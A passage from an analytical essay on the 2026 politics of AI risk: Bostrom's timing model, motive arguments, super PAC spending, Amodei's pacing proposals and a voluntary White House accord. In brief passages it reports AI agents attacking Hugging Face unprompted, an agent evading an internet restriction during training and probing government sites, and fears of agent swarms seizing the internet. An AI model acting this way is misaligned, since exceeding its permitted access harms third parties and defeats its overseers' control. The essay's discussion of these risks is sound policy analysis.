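The longest delays in the last column are overestimates, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Even so, the second row shows that the case for speed can depend heavily on the death rate used. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, launching is better once the risk is below about 19% on Bostrom's figures, but with the actual death rate, waiting is better until it is about 6%.

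He also expects a burst of progress in safety research once developers have a system that could become a superintelligence, because they can then study it directly and use it to help with the research. After that, he expects diminishing returns. In many of his more detailed scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Testing improves the plan further, provided that whoever is in charge will wait when a system fails its tests.

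In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who had long admired Bostrom, classes Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as accelerationism and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label fits only the first part of Bostrom's advice, because he also recommends a pause at the end, which an accelerationist wouldn't want. A commenter on the paper on the forum LessWrong has the more practical worry that people will quote its surgery metaphor as general support for speed and forget how much the calculation leaves out.

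Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, among other things. He says in a preface to another posting of the paper that he had planned to analyse the timing from their point of view too, but set that aside because the text was already so long. The fifth row of the earlier table suggests how much including them could change the answer.

An average life expectancy also doesn't show who lives and who dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years gives the same average as certain death for 97% of people and 1,400 years of life for the rest, an outcome hardly anyone would defend. Similarly, Jones's model treats the death of a tenth of the population as no better than a one-in-ten chance of extinction, though he acknowledges that many people think the risk of extinction is worse.

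A patient chooses surgery for himself, but the people who launch a superintelligence would be choosing for everybody, and people's interests differ. If superintelligence added 20 years to each life, a 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain on average only if the risk of extinction were below 25%, while an 80-year-old with nine years left would gain at any risk up to 69%. Bostrom recognises the conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old, sick or poor, favours an earlier launch. That may be a reason for a government to accept more risk, but it doesn't give a private company the right to impose that risk on people who would refuse.

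Bostrom does not recommend a policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm. People might pause too early, decide it was pointless, and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to secret military projects or less careful countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended. A short pause might also turn into a permanent ban. He thinks it is less risky for a leading developer to use its own lead to take extra precautions, because that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates the current lead at a few months, so even a one-year pause would require rivals to stop together.

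## How have interests and politics shaped the dispute?

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said that the industry should slow down, and much of the argument that followed was about their motives. People on all sides of the dispute had been accusing each other of self-interest since at least 2023. By 2026 they were also spending money on elections, with two rival networks putting more than $110 million into that year's races for Congress to help candidates who shared their views on regulating AI.

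### Baptists and bootleggers

The best-known accusation comes from Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He adapted it from an observation by the economist Bruce Yandle, who noticed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists wanted people to drink less, and bootleggers wanted their legal competitors to close. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are the chief executives he accuses of wanting regulation to shut out competitors.

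Andreessen says the bootleggers usually win because the sincere reformers give them cover. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks are now much larger. A few weeks after the essay came out, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that big companies want rules under which an AI business needs "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people".

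Companies sometimes use regulation to keep out competitors. But Andreessen adds that this happens "even when the Baptists are right", the Baptists being his term for people who sincerely believe regulation is needed. His argument is therefore about who gains from a law, and it leaves open whether AI is dangerous. The risk that large companies will gain is a good reason to write rules that small companies can meet. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, for example, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

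Andreessen also links to several organisations to support his claim that some of the Baptists attack AI for money. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one of the links and found researchers who already worked at Stanford and had started a project on AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, made a cruder accusation on Fox News in September 2026. He said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, dominates the AI labs and is really a "doomsday cult". He said the cult had predicted the end of humanity since the early 2000s, "before AI was a thing", and that its prophecies had no basis in technical reality. Townhall (2026) quotes these remarks with approval.

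The early date proves little, since Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal would warm the planet, long before anyone could measure the warming. Sankar's claim about technical reality is a claim of fact, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months before he made it. He also contrasts people who want "to create a machine god" with practical people who want more jobs and a richer country. Altman and Zuckerberg both promise superintelligence, so his complaint also applies to some leading optimists.

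### Who profits from reassurance?

Critics also question the optimists' motives. The newsletter Disconnect pointed out that Andreessen's firm had been one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency, and said he had turned to promoting AI once that boom collapsed. An investor in AI companies gains if people think AI is wonderful and safe. Andreessen's record with cryptocurrency is a reason to check his promises about AI, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

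People who warn about AI often sell it too. Quartz called Amodei's January 2026 essay a "positioning statement" for Anthropic as well as an assessment of threats. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the first step towards selling shares to the public, at the time Amodei was calling for a slower pace. Such warnings might attract investors by making the product sound powerful or deter them by making regulation more likely, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

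Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to the anti-regulation committee that Andreessen also funded, while Anthropic helped to fund its main opponent. This split doesn't fit Andreessen's claim about the bootleggers, which implies that the largest laboratories should all want strict rules. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and would gain from the same barriers to new competitors, so commercial interest alone can't explain why Brockman and Anthropic funded opposite sides.

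### What a motive can show

Whether a motive should change anyone's mind depends on what the person would have said if the facts had been different. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then its maker warns that it is. The reader's new odds are:

odds after = odds before × P(warning | dangerous) / P(warning | safe)

In this invented example, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and then its maker issues a warning. If the maker would warn 90% of the time whether the model was dangerous or safe, perhaps because warnings bring publicity, the reader should stay at 10%. If it would warn 90% of the time when the model is dangerous and 30% when it is safe, the chance rises to 25%. If warning would hurt the maker enough that it would warn only 5% of the time when the model is safe, the chance rises to 67%.

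A strong motive can make a statement worthless as evidence, but it doesn't normally make the opposite more likely. Someone who learns that a company gains from its warning about AI, or an investor from a reassurance, should ignore the statement and look at the reasons and data behind it. Motives matter most where outsiders can't see the data, which is a good reason to let independent people inspect it.

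Actions that go against a company's interests are also better evidence of its beliefs than its words are. In 2023 Andreessen reasonably advised readers to watch the actions of those who warned about AI while building it. At that time, they were mostly raising money and releasing products. By the autumn of 2026 OpenAI had interrupted its training and dropped a planned release, which is stronger evidence that it believed its own warnings.

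### The charge of hype

A third group distrusts both the promises and the warnings. Its members say that talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful, makes AI sound more powerful than it is and draws attention away from the harm it already does. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel calls the fearful version "criti-hype", criticism that accepts sellers' claims about their products. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made the case in a 2023 Scientific American article, "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argued in its 2025 report "Artificial Power" that the prospect of AGI helps companies excuse the harm they are doing now.

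The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres gave this view its best-known label. In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), they use the initials of transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism as a name for the whole group. These movements overlap in membership, and most hope to transform humanity through technology or give great weight to people in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace them to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that people who want to speed up AI and people who fear it belong to the same tradition.

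Gebru and Torres are right that the two camps share a picture of the future. Yudkowsky and Prakash Narayanan both expect AI to improve itself past human ability. But the label covers people who disagree about whether anyone should build such a machine, and a belief with ugly origins can still be true. Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on history. They argue that engineers make a product safe by specifying what it is for and testing it under those conditions, which nobody can do for a system meant to do everything in any setting. They would prefer AI built for defined tasks, and someone who fears loss of control could agree with all of this.

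Some of these critics also directly answer the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In "The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk", a 2023 article in the magazine Noema, several AI researchers argued that AI is a poor candidate for a rival species because it depends on people for its hardware and electricity. That rebuttal will hold for as long as people run the mines, factories and power stations.

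The accusation of hype includes a factual claim, that AI is much weaker than both camps say, which later evidence has undermined. In December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* called existential-risk talk "speculative ideology" and argued that sixty years without recursive self-improvement or strategic misalignment should lower readers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe. That reasoning was sensible, but METR has since found that AI roughly doubled the pace of some research at Anthropic, and hundreds of agents have attacked a company without being told to. Neither event is a catastrophe or a runaway process, but anyone who became more sceptical because such things hadn't happened should now partly reverse that change.

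The claim about present harms doesn't depend on how powerful AI becomes. *Humanity in the Age of AI* quotes Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, who said in November 2025 that AI "is already killing us today". She blamed lost jobs, spying, false information and the power a few companies have gained. People can disagree with her wording and still accept that these harms are serious. The harms need attention whether or not a worse danger is coming.

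### Do stories about extinction distract people?

In 2023 the editors of Nature told people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday because AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to them, quotes their statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors assumed that attention to one danger takes attention away from another, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested that assumption.

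Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Participants were American, except in the second experiment, which also included Britons. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, another read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was, and how large its impact would be.

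The frightening headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. In the first experiment those ratings rose instead, by 0.18 points. The results for impact were less tidy:

| Effect of extinction headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
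|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured this way | +0.12, weak evidence |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36, weak evidence | +0.07, no clear effect |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, no clear effect |

Only the fall of 0.42 points looks like distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, and with that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance if there were no real effects. After they corrected for this, the fall just missed the threshold, and it didn't reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants. People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

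This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that a frightening headline makes readers care less about bias or jobs. But the participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. Also, most of the critics worry about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, says the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and the attention of regulators. A small agency would find it harder to investigate two problems at once than a reader would to worry about both. To test for effects on institutions, researchers would have to follow budgets and hearings over several years.

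Warnings about extinction from AI were more prominent in 2026 than ever before, but candidates in that year's American elections still campaigned successfully on data centres, which voters blame for rising electricity bills.

### Money in the midterm elections

Andreessen's argument from motive also became the stated reason for a political campaign. In an essay on the "precautionary empire", a16z repeats the story of Baptists and bootleggers and says that this "is exactly why we built our policy and political program". His 2023 essay already had a political purpose. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

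The main vehicle is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that started in August 2025. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes how the network's founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The strategy is to raise a very large sum, punish a few opponents and support friendly candidates in both parties. One affiliate backs Democrats, another backs Republicans, and a non-profit arm can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025. The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year.

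Public First, a network that Amodei and other advocates of AI safety fund, supports stricter rules. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for both:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending in the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
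| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Bores, who wrote New York's state law on AI, ran for a seat in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. On these figures his supporters spent almost twice as much as Leading the Future, yet people often cite his defeat as proof of what the industry's money can do. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of official records, gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. It quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

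The win rates in the last row don't measure influence either, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who had little record on AI and would have won anyway. As polls turned against the industry, both networks mostly withdrew from close races. Sledge (2026), reporting for The Intercept in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, attributes the change of tactics to a backlash in both parties. Bot Mutiny reports that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election, and that Leading the Future sent over $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group says the use of these companies broke disclosure rules.

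The largest late spending went to South Carolina's Senate race, where a committee closely linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million behind the Republican Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. (NDTV Profit puts the sum at $4.1 million.) *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the election results a "crushing blow" to the campaign against regulation. That claims too much, because Democrats won across the country, including in states where AI was a minor issue, and nobody can say how many votes AI changed. An exit poll did find that two thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good.

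Greg Brockman and his wife promised $50 million to the AI super PAC Leading the Future and paid half of it. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that in late September 2026 he told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give the rest because it had become "so much of a distraction". Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, connects the withdrawal with intense public criticism. None of his reported remarks suggests that he had changed his mind about regulation or risk. A separate $25 million went to Donald Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc*.

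### "Go ahead"

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since the summer. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had done little damage only because the agents weren't more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage.

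Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei doesn't want to stop training models. He thinks the pause that many people demanded in 2023 made little sense, because studying the systems of that time to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two would be useful now because present systems misbehave in instructive ways. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists how he would use that time, including work on alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

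Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. According to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported a slower pace. Amodei wanted the government to protect companies from antitrust suits if they agreed on limits, but Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed outside evaluators but insisted that a handful of companies should not control AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and said Meta had delayed one of its own models.

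The most pointed answer came from David Sacks, who had been Trump's adviser on AI and still chaired the president's council on science and technology. "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead", he wrote, in a post that The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes at length. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic set the pace, so they could slow down whenever they liked. He told them to stop pretending their motives were altruistic, since they faced enormous claims for damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack, and customers wanted reliable models anyway. Demanding regulation as a condition of restraint, he said, would look like "blackmail". Bolt (2026) took his side in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, published on the conservative site Townhall.

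Sacks is right that a company can hold back an unreleased model today if it believes the model is dangerous. But his theory about motives leaves the companies no way to show that they are worried, because if they slow down, he calls it good business, and if they don't, he says their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture".

He also passes over the problem of slowing down alone. In a simple example with made-up numbers, five companies each gain 3 units by racing ahead, but each one that races makes an accident more likely, which takes 1 unit from all five, including itself. If all five race, each ends up with 3 − 5 = −2. If all five hold back, each gets 0. But a company that holds back while the others race gets −4, so it does better to race as well, even though all five would prefer a joint slowdown. A company that thought an accident very likely or very harmful would stop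 regardless of what the others did. When companies' beliefs are less extreme, an agreement can produce a slowdown that they wouldn't choose separately.

Sacks's alternative to new rules is product liability, the duty of a manufacturer to pay for the harm its product does. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, observes that Europe has already chosen this route, with strict rules that start on 9 December. Liability gives companies a real incentive to prevent moderate harm. Its weakness is that a company can't pay more than it has. If an accident with probability p would do damage D, and the company's assets are worth A, then the most it can expect to pay is:

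expected payment = p × min(D, A)

Once the damage exceeds a company's assets, further damage costs the company nothing. A large company might cover part of the botnet damage that Amodei describes, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

### Pauses and a voluntary accord

OpenAI had already slowed down before anyone wrote about pacing. In August 2026 it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls, and it held back its largest planned training run. It restarted that run on 28 August, though the Indian Express still described it as on hold in mid-September. OpenAI announced a longer pause after an agent got round an internet restriction during training on 20 September. It said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had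 access to tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) that the company would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses partly support Sacks, since OpenAI needed neither a law nor an agreement with competitors to pause. But they were short or tied to one company's particular failure, so they don't show that a company would pause for a year while its rivals continued.

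On 29 September Trump and six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so although an outside auditor can find out whether a company keeps its promises, the company may change them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, says the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

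Amodei therefore asked for legislation in November. His outline would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set "speed limits" to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely, and pace the development of the most advanced AI more generally. Congress now has members who know the subject, including Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote state AI laws in Colorado and California respectively and won House seats with Public First's help.

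### Which decisions depended on dismissing the risk?

Someone can take the danger of superintelligence seriously and still decide to keep building AI. Amodei takes it seriously, yet he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that democracies must not let authoritarian states build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. His company also earns its money from AI, and any of these reasons could weigh most with him.

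The campaign against Bores is harder to explain unless Leading the Future's donors dismissed the risks of superintelligence. If they feared only that regulation would protect big companies, they had little reason to single him out, because New York's law, like California's, targets the largest developers. Some may have objected to different rules in every state, which is a respectable reason to prefer a federal law. Investors' financial interests would also explain the campaign. But a donor who thought superintelligence might kill everyone would probably have wanted some safety law in force while Congress decided.

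In his September post, Sacks accepted that an AI product could enable "a truly damaging cyberattack". He opposed the companies' plan because he distrusted their motives and doubted that China would join an agreement. The White House's preference for a voluntary accord also has several possible causes, including Trump's promise never to "stifle" AI, the companies' lobbying and competition with China. The administration still saw enough risk in AI to agree with China in September on setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

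Competition with China is the most common explanation, but it leads people to different policies. Andreessen, who ranks Chinese dominance above every other risk, concludes that companies should build "as fast and aggressively as they can", in a passage that buchman.co.il reproduces. Amodei is also determined to stay ahead of China, but by restricting technology exports to it while American companies slow down. They disagree because Andreessen has ruled out losing control of AI. If that can happen, building it before China does would not be enough to make the United States safe.
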